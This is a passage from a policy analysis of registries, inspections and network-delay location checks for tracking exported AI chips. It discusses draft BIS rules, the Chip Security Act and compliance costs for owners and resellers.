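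BIS could avoid many of the privacy conflicts by keeping people's names out of routine reports and collecting ownership details once, before the first large purchase. It should resolve conflicts with secrecy laws before delivery. If a buyer says that its country's law might prevent it from reporting, the seller can ask it to get approval to report before the chips are delivered, and cancel the sale if the buyer can't get it. If the conflict remained after delivery, BIS would have to choose between excusing the company and punishing it for obeying its own government.

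### What allied governments can do themselves

Allied governments could avoid some of these conflicts by collecting reports under their own laws. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* finds that allies can generally restrict exports of advanced chips even when no international agreement lists the chips. An EU regulation lets member states do this on public security grounds, and the Netherlands used that power for chip-making equipment in 2023. Japan used a 1949 law to require export licences for 23 types of equipment.

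In some ways, U.S. allies have much narrower powers than the United States. No ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The EU has no list like the Entity List, so it has to sanction particular companies instead. Japan's list covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, so it would miss a company that smuggled chips to train chatbots.

A power to control exports does not necessarily include a power to make two domestic companies report a sale between them. Germany could probably require a report when servers leave the EU, but it might need a new law to track a sale from one Berlin company to another.

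Unless the duty applies to chips wherever they are, companies can also avoid it by moving their business abroad. When Japan tightened its controls on chemicals for South Korea's chip industry in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. A chip reseller could similarly move its stock to a country with no reporting duty.

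A delay between announcing a rule and enforcing it can also cause trouble. The Netherlands and Japan announced their controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023 but did not enforce them until that summer and autumn. Chinese imports of this equipment rose to $5 billion in June and July 2023, from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Allies planning a registry should therefore set the opening inventory date before announcing the rule, or owners could move chips before they are counted.

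The United States can offer governments easier access to chips in return for their help. In August 2025, a former BIS official suggested that Malaysia's new notice rule might persuade Washington to loosen its restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025). Fifteen months later, BIS put Malaysia among the five countries where most buyers need a licence. BIS had reasons, since Malaysia's rule was weak, but other governments may now doubt that a registry would get them better treatment. BIS could state in advance which reporting system would qualify a country for an exemption.

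### American, national and international registries

| | US-run registry | Parallel national registries | International registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects reports | BIS | Each government | A body created by agreement |
| Main advantage | One record follows a chip across borders | Local courts and police can enforce the duty | More governments might accept it |
| Main weakness | Foreign owners may not file | Chips can disappear between registries | Negotiations could take years |

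BIS could start a US-run registry soonest, and the same rules would apply to a chip in Malaysia as to one in Indonesia. Avellar and Grunewald would like a registry to include reexports from third countries, but they warn that resellers and governments may not cooperate everywhere. BIS would also learn a lot about other countries' computing power while giving them nothing in return.

Parallel registries would have to pass records to each other. When the 150 servers left Malaysia, the Malaysian registry would need to keep their records open until the Indonesian registry confirmed their arrival, as a seller's record stays open until the buyer confirms receipt. If Indonesia had no registry, the Malaysian record would end with the export. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies share one registry with a unique identifier for every chip, and begin with technical working groups on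 what data centres should report and how governments should exchange that information. Even if the allies kept separate registries, a common identifier would let them match records.

The global registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would collect production volumes, technical specifications and sales records from chip factories and suppliers. Governments could use its data to refuse export licences to companies with suspicious records, but the registry would not control exports. Regional groups would coordinate inspections and align penalties. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations would be a useful group to try this with, because four of the five countries in BIS's November 2026 rule are members.

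An international registry would be easier to run if few countries held many chips. Scher and Thiergart make this point about agreements to limit AI development, and note that export controls help by concentrating chips in fewer places. But other governments are unlikely to accept a registry that covers their chips and not American ones, so the United States would have to register its domestic chips too, which draft section 743.7 is written to avoid.

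The most practical starting point is probably a US-run registry with a published data format. Allied governments could collect reports from their own companies in that format and forward them to BIS, withholding personal details unless an investigator asked for them. Companies in other countries would report to BIS directly. If governments later agreed on an international registry, they could transfer the records without asking every owner to file again.

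## Checking reports by inspection and on-chip location

Each entry in a chip registry would start as an owner's unverified report. BIS could check it by sending an inspector to see the chip, or by timing the chip's response to a signal sent over the internet, which gives its rough location. Grunewald and Aird wanted a registry partly because it would make random inspections possible, since BIS needs a list of chips to draw a random sample from.

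### How many chips BIS would have to inspect

Suppose the registry lists a million chips and 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, are missing from their recorded addresses. An inspector who checks one chip at random has a 99 percent chance of finding it in place. The chance of finding two chips in place is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent, and it keeps falling with each extra check. BIS has to make enough checks that an unbroken run of chips in place becomes unlikely:

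**(1 − share missing)ⁿ = 1 − confidence**

Here n is the number of checks, and confidence is the chance of finding at least one missing chip. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

**n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − share missing)**

For 90 percent confidence, n is ln(0.10) ÷ ln(0.99), or 229.1, so BIS would need 230 checks. For 99 percent confidence, it would need 459. A programme of 500 inspections would have a 99.3 percent chance of success, so BIS could make fewer than half as many if it accepted 90 percent.

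| Chips missing out of a million | Checks for 90% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 10,000 | 230 | 459 |
| 100,000 | 22 | 44 |

The number of checks needed depends much more on the share of chips missing than on the total number of chips. If the registry held ten million chips and 1 percent were missing, BIS would still need 230 checks. For a single owner with 1,000 chips, ten of them missing, it would need only slightly fewer, 205.

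A round of inspections is useful even if it finds no missing chips. If all 230 sampled chips are in place, BIS can be 90 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the chips in the registry are missing. Existing estimates of smuggling rely on vendor counts, press reports and guesses about detection rates, so even a small random sample would give a better measurement for the chips it covers.

### What the calculation assumes

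The formula works only if every chip in the registry has the same chance of selection. If inspectors mostly visited large data centres in Singapore because they are easy to reach and their operators cooperate, they would learn little about small resellers elsewhere. BIS should also inspect buyers that look suspicious, but it should keep those results separate, since including them would exaggerate the overall share of missing chips.

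The sample can include only registered chips, so no number of random checks will reveal that an unregistered chip is missing.

The formula also treats each check as independent, but smuggled chips tend to disappear together. Suppose the million chips are spread equally over 1,000 sites, and the 10,000 missing ones are the entire contents of ten of them. An inspector would learn nothing from checking a second chip at the same site, so 230 checks would mean about 230 trips. If every site were missing 1 percent of its chips instead, an inspector could do nearly all the checks at one site. The Malaysian case, in which about 2,400 H100s left for China, looks more like the first pattern. Making 230 trips would be a large commitment for an agency that made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021. Grunewald and Aird suggest a mail-in programme instead, which would save the trip but put the chip out of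 use while it was away.

The inspector must be able to identify the chip, either by opening the server to read a label or by running a cryptographic check. Owners may try to deceive inspectors, so BIS should give as little notice of a visit as possible.

Finally, the formula assumes that a chip missing from its address is evidence of a problem. If another 1 percent of chips were listed at the wrong address because of clerical errors, about half of the apparent losses would be false alarms.

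### How network delay limits where a chip can be

A location check can cover far more chips than inspectors can visit. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares several methods and describes those based on network delay as the most promising. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to identify itself, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

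Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

**Maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delay. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance. A very cautious checker could use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

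A fast reply is therefore much better evidence than a slow one. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there to a landmark in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. A server that should be in Johor cannot be in Shenzhen if it answers in 2 milliseconds, but a 30-millisecond answer could come from Shenzhen or from Johor over a congested network. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. Landmarks in different places narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

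The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the median accuracy of such methods at about 60 miles and argues that this is enough to identify the country almost every time. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish Singapore from Johor, which is just across a narrow strait. A location check might therefore not show that the 150 servers in the fictitious sale had moved. Data centres close to China's land borders would be even harder to check.

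The method also depends on keeping the key inside the chip secret. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access to the chip could extract the key. The paper instead proposes identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware. The technique recognised GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

### What a location check leaves out

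A successful check shows that a particular chip was switched on and within a certain distance of a landmark at a certain time. It does not show who owns or uses the chip. If the Malaysian firm sold its servers to another company and left them in the same hall, the chips' replies would not change. The same would be true if the firm leased out the servers or rented their computing power to a remote customer in China.

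A chip cannot reply if it has failed or is switched off, as every chip in transit or in a warehouse is. Some working chips cannot reply either, because their owners run them in data centres with no outside connection for security reasons.

BIS might face many unanswered checks even without any smuggling, because chips fail. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence, the location tool it introduced in 2025, now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. At the 5 percent annual failure rate in the 2023 CNAS paper, about 5,000 of those would stop responding each year, more than twice the number of GPUs in the Malaysian case.

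On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), the tool is free and customers can use it to show BIS auditors where their chips are. It estimates location from server data and communication delay (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

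Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date, a list of covered chips or a penalty for operators that refuse. Current coverage is also small compared with the 136,000 or more Nvidia GPUs that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The requirement applies to neoclouds, so a trading company that buys servers and sends them on might never have to install the tool.

### Comparing paper reports with location checks

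| | Transfer reports | Location checks |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any chip the rule includes, even if it is switched off | Chips that are running, connected and able to sign a reply |
| Older chips | The same as for new ones | Poor or none |
| Privacy | BIS learns who owns the chips and who their customers are | The checker learns roughly where the chips are |
| Cost | Staff time for every transfer | A software update and a network of landmarks |
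| Typical failure | Nobody files, and BIS does not notice | A chip stops responding, and BIS does not know why |

Which older chips could use on-chip location checks is partly in dispute. Nvidia reportedly says its tool's signed reports work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the generations after the H100. But researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks with H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so H100s might be added later if Nvidia supported them. A100s, which are older still, would probably need paper reports and inspections.

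Transformer cites research suggesting that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million. IAPS estimated that a global system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It might need less new equipment, since the H100 demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers. Most of this cost would stay the same however often chips changed hands, whereas each sale adds to the cost of transfer reports.

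A location check is less intrusive than a report in one way, because it need not reveal the owner's customers or the data on the chip. But it is continuous, so a company that would accept telling BIS about a sale once might still object to regular signals from its data centre, especially if a foreign government controls the landmarks.

Inspections and on-chip location checks work best together because they fail in different circumstances. If a GPU stops responding to location checks, a destruction report with proof from the recycler can explain why. Without such a report, an inspector has a reason to visit. A location check can also expose a false report, for example if a server that its owner declared destroyed responds from a data centre in Jakarta.

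If the 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case had supported regular location checks, those checks could have shown that all of them stopped responding within a few days of each other. GPUs rarely fail that way, so BIS could have asked the data centre's operator about it while the servers were still in transit. Without a transfer report from the seller, though, BIS might not have known whom to ask.

### From the first Chip Security Act to the June 2026 draft

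Congress has shown more interest in location checks than in transfer reports. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and later versions gave the Commerce Department more time and more choice:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | 28 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A way to verify that nobody has diverted them | The same, in line with Commerce's own recommendations |
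| Reports of suspected diversion | Required | Required | Optional |
| Government record of chips and users | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* would have required every controlled accelerator to have location verification before export, reexport or in-country transfer. It would also have required anyone with a licence or other authorisation to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

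The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a different version in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main clauses in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Commerce would have a year to act and could accept periodic inspections instead of location technology. The final rule would have to include a duty to tell BIS whenever the chosen method still failed, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, to confirm that a chip had not gone to a prohibited country.

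A failed check was in some ways a better trigger for reporting than the original one, credible information. Much like the knowledge standard for other violations, the original trigger gives exporters a reason not to look for problems. After a failed check, they have to report even if they haven't looked.

By 28 June, Huizenga had drafted the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) changed one phrase in the reporting clause, from the committee's "includes" to "may include", which made the reporting duty an optional part of the final rule. Commerce could therefore require chips to pass regular checks without requiring anyone to tell BIS when a chip failed.

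The June draft lists four kinds of acceptable check:

- periodic audits or inventories at the user's approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks using network delay
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing

A company can use the second only if it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. For an American cloud company with data centres abroad, this could mean little more than a yearly inventory statement. The largest owners might therefore comply entirely through paperwork, without the tracking technology that most of the debate has been about.

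Commerce would have 210 days to assess the options and report to Congress, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to finish it. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of a waiver, with supporting figures. The draft does not apply to chips inside the United States.

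Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects to the delays and to the word "periodic", which would allow inspections at predictable intervals. The second objection is reasonable because the sampling calculation depends on random selection. Commerce could fix this in its rule without a change to the bill.

### Why the Act is not a transfer-reporting law

All three versions deal with suspected diversion, whereas draft section 743.7 would require reports of ordinary business. The 150-server sale shows the difference:

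| What happens | Draft section 743.7 | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| The Singaporean company sells the servers to the Malaysian firm | Report | No report |
| The servers pass a location check in Johor | No report | No report |
| The servers stop responding | No report, unless they have moved or changed owner | Report if the failure continues, but only if Commerce adopts the optional duty |
| The Malaysian firm resells them to an honest buyer in the same hall | Report if the buyer is foreign | No report |

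An honest company might never file a report under the Act's reporting duty, but it would file routinely under the draft regulation. BIS needs the routine reports to interpret those filed under the Act. Without the routine reports, a report that 150 servers have stopped responding might name a company that lawfully sold them a year earlier.

### Industry objections and supporters' replies

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, and the technology lobby group TechNet wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee asking it to reconsider the bill. According to Transformer, they called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. They warned that the bill could cost too much and still fail to achieve its goals.

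Critics also argued that 180 days was too short, since major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Supporters replied that the chips already had what was needed. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer at the Future of Life Institute, did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia. IAPS thought the job could take as little as six months.

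Nvidia's own conduct makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible for new chips. According to a November 2026 summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that Nvidia told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. That is an account of a private conversation, but Nvidia has since promised to require location checks from some of its customers. It is still unclear whether the checks would catch enough smugglers to justify the trouble, because nobody has published results from using them against smuggling.

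Another objection is that foreign customers will distrust chips that report their location and buy from Huawei instead. Nvidia has linked tracking to fears of "backdoors" and "kill switches", which would let an outsider access or disable a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids such features.

The June draft says that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch or anything else that hinders the chip, which is weaker than a ban. The May 2025 text had no such clause and directed Commerce to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, so the industry's early concern had some basis. Delay-based checks need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, but a buyer in Riyadh or Jakarta may distrust the American government whatever the bill says.

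Supporters also stress that companies would have a choice of method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that each company could pick a physical or a software method, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that audits would suit data centres with no outside connection. Under the June draft, however, Commerce could require different methods for different regions and companies, so companies might not get to choose.

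The industry has already won much of what it asked for in 2025. The June draft begins with a feasibility assessment, requires extensive consultation and doubles the original deadline. It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical hardware changes, though it does not forbid Commerce to do so.

### The defence bill in December 2026

By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Beijing had denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chip-making equipment.

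Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last they needed to join the defence package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

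As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text. Faisal describes the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. That description fits the June draft but leaves unclear whether reporting failed checks will be mandatory.

The June draft's clause on government records, the one most relevant to transfer reporting, would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. The May 2025 text would have let Commerce demand the necessary information only from holders of licences and other authorisations. The June draft extends that to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing a chip that is being exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. That would probably include a Malaysian reseller that had never dealt with BIS. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help with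 enforcement now and with checking international agreements later. If Congress enacts the clause as drafted, BIS will have explicit authority to build most of a chip registry, but no obligation to do so.

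## Estimating the cost to legitimate buyers and resellers

Filing transfer reports would probably cost a legitimate owner less than 0.3 percent of the chips' price. A rule that also made the owner wait a month before selling could cost another 3.5 percent. These figures come from the worked example below, because the published estimates give little detail on what individual owners would pay.

### The published estimates

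Grunewald and Aird expected reporting to take about one full-time employee per exporting company. Large sellers already record their sales in software, they reasoned, so someone would only need to retrieve the records, format them and send them to BIS. But they did not show a calculation or adjust for company size. A salary that is trivial for Nvidia would be a heavy cost for a reseller with a staff of ten. Grunewald and Fist later called the cost "minor and manageable" without giving a figure. They expected large sellers to automate their reports and small distributors to prepare theirs by hand.

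For BIS, Grunewald and Aird put the cost of a registry with random inspections at $10 million to $12 million a year. They credit the estimate to Fist, so the same figure in the 2023 CNAS paper is not a second opinion. The CNAS paper breaks it down:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 33 staff at $300,000 each | $9.9 million |
| 100 spare chips to lend to owners, replaced every five years | $0.8 million |
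| Cameras and scanners | $0.12 million |
| 500 inspections by post at $200 each | $0.1 million |
| Total | $10.92 million |

Three of the 33 staff would work at a central office and the other 30 in US commercial offices around the world. At 500 inspections a year, each of those 30 would check about 17 chips, and the programme would cost nearly $22,000 per inspection, not much less than the price of an H100. Each extra inspection would add $200, so ten times as many would add only $900,000. The paper also puts the cost of inspecting 30,000 chips a year at $10 million to $12 million, but at that rate the total would be about $16.8 million. A pilot that used BIS's existing inspectors might cost less than $1 million.

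The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more employees under the Chip Security Act, at $240,000 each, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). They would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress.

CBO also considered the cost to companies that don't need a licence but could be required to provide information under the bill. It expected them to have the information already and to spend less than $214 million a year in total, the level above which federal law treats a mandate on business as costly, but it gave no more precise estimate. The June 2026 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would require the Commerce Department to analyse the costs of chip security measures, so better official figures may follow.

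### What similar filings cost

Official estimates for two existing reporting systems give a better idea of the time each filing takes:

| | Radioactive sources | Thermal cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | 977 licensees | About 30 exporters |
| Time per filing | 5 to 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Total time for filers each year | 2,181 hours | 60 hours |
| Yearly cost to the agency | $3.4 million | $2,400 |

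The NRC estimates that an online submission takes about five minutes and usually covers three transactions. An emailed form takes about nine minutes and a batch upload takes 15. Reporting takes a little over two hours per licensee each year, excluding the annual stock check. At the NRC's staff rate of $317 an hour, licensees' time costs a total of $691,377 a year, about a fifth of what the NRC spends running the system.

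Even these figures are rough. The NRC's text refers to 480 batch uploads a year, all from one licensee, but its table has 3,279. Using the lower number would reduce the total from 2,181 hours to about 1,481.

Early estimates for the same system were much too low. The NRC's *Summary of Information Collection Request* (2005) forecast 2,587 responses taking 412 hours. Twenty years later, the NRC's *Information Collection* (2025) put the yearly figures at 17,825 responses and 2,181 hours. The expected cost to industry through 2016 also rose before the system opened, from $1.7 million in the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule on National Source Tracking* (2005) to $3.9 million, or about $2,889 per licensee, in the final rule in the Federal Register a year later.

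Exporters had a reason to welcome the thermal-camera rule because they would no longer need licences for the sales they reported, which would save about 1,750 hours of applications a year. BIS expected them to spend 15 minutes sorting their data and 45 minutes checking and sending it. The reports therefore replaced 29 times as much paperwork as they created. Draft section 743.7 would add reports without replacing any licence applications, because it would operate alongside the licensing rules.

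### Three owners

Suppose three organisations have to report. A large cloud company moves or sells 40,000 H100s a year and files 50 reports. A mid-sized reseller sells 2,000 H100s in 40 sales. A Dutch university sells one old cluster of 200 A100s to a company in Poland.

The example assumes a rule stricter than draft section 743.7, one that sets no minimum quantity and requires a serial number for every GPU. The university's 25 servers would be below the draft's threshold. The example uses the chip prices Rahman lists, $25,000 for an H100 and $7,000 for an A100.

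| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cost per hour | $60 | $120 |
| Set-up time, cloud company | 500 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Set-up time, reseller | 20 hours | 80 hours |
| Set-up time, university | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| Time per filing | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| Time per chip | 6 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Share of filings with an error | 1% | 19% |
| Time to correct each error | 1 hour | 8 hours |
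| Chips that must wait 30 days | None | 10% for the cloud company, 50% for the reseller, all for the university |

The $120 an hour is CBO's $240,000 salary figure spread over 2,000 hours. The times per filing are close to the NRC's online estimate and BIS's camera estimate. The reseller's 80 hours of set-up comes from a company that commented on the NRC's rule and thought the NRC had underestimated the work. The 19 percent error rate is the share of transfers that auditors found were missing receipts in the NRC's first years. The rest are guesses, including six seconds per chip if software reads the serial numbers and three minutes if someone opens the server and scans them.

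Delay is expensive because chips lose value quickly. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 37 percent a year. If the price of an existing chip falls enough to match that gain, the chip loses about 2.5 percent of its value in 30 days. Interest at 12 percent a year adds 1 percent, so a month in storage costs about 3.5 percent of the price, or $875 for an H100.

| First-year cost | Cloud company | Reseller | University |
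|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $30,000 to $480,000 | $1,200 to $9,600 | $240 to $2,400 |
| Filings | $300 to $6,000 | $240 to $4,800 | $6 to $120 |
| Listing the chips | $4,000 to $240,000 | $200 to $12,000 | $20 to $1,200 |
| Correcting errors | $30 to $9,120 | $24 to $7,296 | $1 to $182 |
| **All paperwork** | **$34,330 to $735,120** | **$1,664 to $33,696** | **$267 to $3,902** |
| Paperwork as a share of chip price | 0.003% to 0.07% | 0.003% to 0.07% | 0.02% to 0.3% |
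| Delay | $0 to $3.5 million | $0 to $875,000 | $0 to $49,000 |
| Paperwork and delay as a share of chip price | 0.003% to 0.4% | 0.003% to 1.8% | 0.02% to 3.8% |

In the high case, delay accounts for more than four-fifths of the cost to each owner, so a rule's cost depends much more on who has to wait than on how long the form is.

After the first year, the cloud company would spend about 2,100 hours a year in the high case, close to Grunewald and Aird's figure of one full-time employee. The reseller would spend about 200. The university would pay the most relative to the value of its chips, because its setup work covers only one sale and its chips are cheaper.

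Paperwork costs up to about $20 per chip, whatever the chip is worth. That hardly matters for an H100, but it is 4 percent of the price of an old chip that sells for $500. If the buyer also has to confirm the serial numbers, it will have similar costs.

### Costs that do not appear on a timesheet

A leak from the registry could expose a reseller's customer list. If a reseller earning a 5 percent margin on $50 million of sales lost one customer in twenty because of a leak, its profit would fall by $125,000 a year, nearly four times its paperwork costs in the high case.

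Lenders might also refuse to release money until they see proof that BIS has accepted the report. A one-week delay in payment for the earlier sale of 150 servers, with $30 million worth of chips, would add about $69,000 in interest at a 12 percent annual rate. An automatic receipt would avoid most of this cost.

Chips without purchase records could become harder to sell. The university may have bought its A100s in 2021 from a distributor that has since closed, and may have lost the invoices. If buyers offered 10 percent less because of the missing records, the university would lose $140,000, about 36 times its highest paperwork cost. BIS could prevent much of this loss by letting owners register existing chips in an opening inventory without a full purchase history.

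Some small sellers would probably stop dealing in these chips rather than learn the rules. Small buyers would then have fewer places to shop, and owners of old servers would get fewer bids. Some sellers might carry on without reporting, which would leave BIS knowing less about them than before. Small businesses make up 48 percent of the organisations that report radioactive sources, so a tracking system can include them. But state regulators license and can inspect most of these organisations, and the NRC does the same for the rest. BIS has no such relationship with most small resellers.

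### What legitimate owners would gain

The discount on undocumented chips would partly benefit owners with good records. If buyers preferred chips with a clean ownership history, the cloud company could get a better price for its used servers. Buyers would also be less likely to buy stolen or diverted chips and then lose warranty repairs.

Better tracking could bring a larger gain by making wider export bans less likely. Grunewald and Aird argue that a registry would let BIS detect smuggling early, so the agency could ask exporters to tighten their checks before restricting a whole country. There is some evidence that smuggling leads to wider controls. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* attributes BIS's repeated expansion of the rules partly to smuggling. The controls covered China and a few other countries in 2022 but all except 18 countries by 2025, under a rule that BIS later dropped.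 The November 2026 licence requirements for five countries were also a response to the risk of diversion.

But nobody has shown that a registry would have prevented either decision. It might even have the opposite effect by revealing more smuggling than BIS knew about. Convergence Analysis expected a registry to have little effect on innovation because reporting does not restrict anyone. But it also noted that a registry would make later restrictions easier to impose, and companies have good reason to worry about that.

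BIS could make the gain much more certain by writing it into the rule, as it did for thermal cameras. It could drop a licence requirement for buyers with a good reporting record. If that spared the reseller a 30-day wait on half its sales, the reseller would save $875,000 a year, far more than its reports would cost.

### How Canada's firearms registry went over budget

In 1995, the Canadian government told Parliament that its new firearms programme would cost taxpayers a net C$2 million. It expected to spend C$119 million and collect C$117 million in fees. By 2000, the Department of Justice expected to have spent at least C$1 billion and collected about C$140 million by 2005. A December 2002 report by the auditor general, Sheila Fraser, made these figures widely known.

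The well-known comparison of C$2 million with C$1 billion sets a net cost against gross spending. Gross spending rose about eightfold, while the net cost rose from C$2 million to about C$860 million. Both figures cover licensing gun owners as well as registering their guns.

The department had meant to concentrate on high-risk owners but ended up applying elaborate controls to everyone. Several provinces refused to run the programme, so the federal government had to run it there. Staff had to sort out mistakes in many applications, and the computer system needed repeated changes. The government also reduced and refunded fees to encourage people to comply, so it collected far less per dollar spent than it had planned.

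The number of applicants is the cause least likely to affect BIS. Canada had to deal with about two million gun owners, while controlled accelerators belong mainly to a far smaller number of companies. The other causes could all recur. Foreign governments might refuse to help, as the provinces did. Owners would make mistakes, especially with serial numbers. BIS changes its chip rules often, and each change could mean rewriting the software. The NRC added 97 optional fields to its system for licensees' benefit, but no licensee has ever used one. The NRC keeps the fields because removing them would cost money.

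Relying on revenue from fines is also risky. Grunewald and Fist's argument that fines could pay for stronger enforcement depends on the same kind of net estimate that failed in Canada. If the $10.92 million programme in the CNAS paper grew by the same factor as Canadian spending, it would cost about $92 million a year, nearly half of BIS's 2025 budget. This figure illustrates the risk and is not a forecast. BIS could limit the risk by starting with a small pilot, fixing the list of required fields before it buys software, and publishing the gross cost every year. Fraser's main complaint was that Parliament had not been told as the costs rose.

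### Making the rule cheaper

The savings below use the high case for the three owners.

| Measure | Saving | What BIS would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer | Nearly all costs for the smallest buyers and sellers | Chips that smugglers buy in small lots |
| Let the cloud company file four times a year instead of 50 | $5,520 | Up to three months' warning |
| Provide free software that lists the chips | $232,000 for the cloud company, $11,600 for the reseller | No coverage, if the software works |
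| Stop tracking old models such as the A100 | About $53,000 for the university | Any record of older chips that still work |

CNAS suggested the eight-chip exemption for its inspection programme, provided that small purchases remained a small part of the market. In a reporting rule, it would let a smuggler collect 2,400 GPUs in 300 unreported purchases. It would also leave gaps in the histories of honest owners' chips. The NRC rejected a similar exemption for owners with small holdings because radioactive sources would have moved in and out of its system as they changed hands. A better exemption would cover only the small buyer, which would file nothing until it resold the chips. The seller would still name the buyer in its report.

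Bulk filing saves less than 1 percent of the cloud company's paperwork, because most of the work is setting up the system and listing the chips. It makes sense for moves between a company's own buildings, where BIS can usually wait for the new address. For sales to unfamiliar buyers, a three-month delay in reporting gives the chips more than enough time to reach China.

Dropping old models from the registry would help the owners for whom paperwork is most expensive relative to the chip's price. The NRC similarly tells licensees to stop reporting a radioactive source once it decays below the threshold, though it keeps the old record. But an A100 does not lose computing power with age, and developers can still combine thousands of them. BIS could instead keep old models in the registry but exempt them from any waiting period, which would remove $49,000 of the university's $53,000 cost.

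Free reporting software looks like the best value. BIS or the manufacturers could supply one tool that reads the serial numbers, fills in the form and checks it for mistakes. Small sellers would benefit most from the simpler set-up because they have few sales to spread the cost over. The main danger is that a single fault or break-in could affect every company using the tool, so BIS should publish the file format and let companies write their own software.
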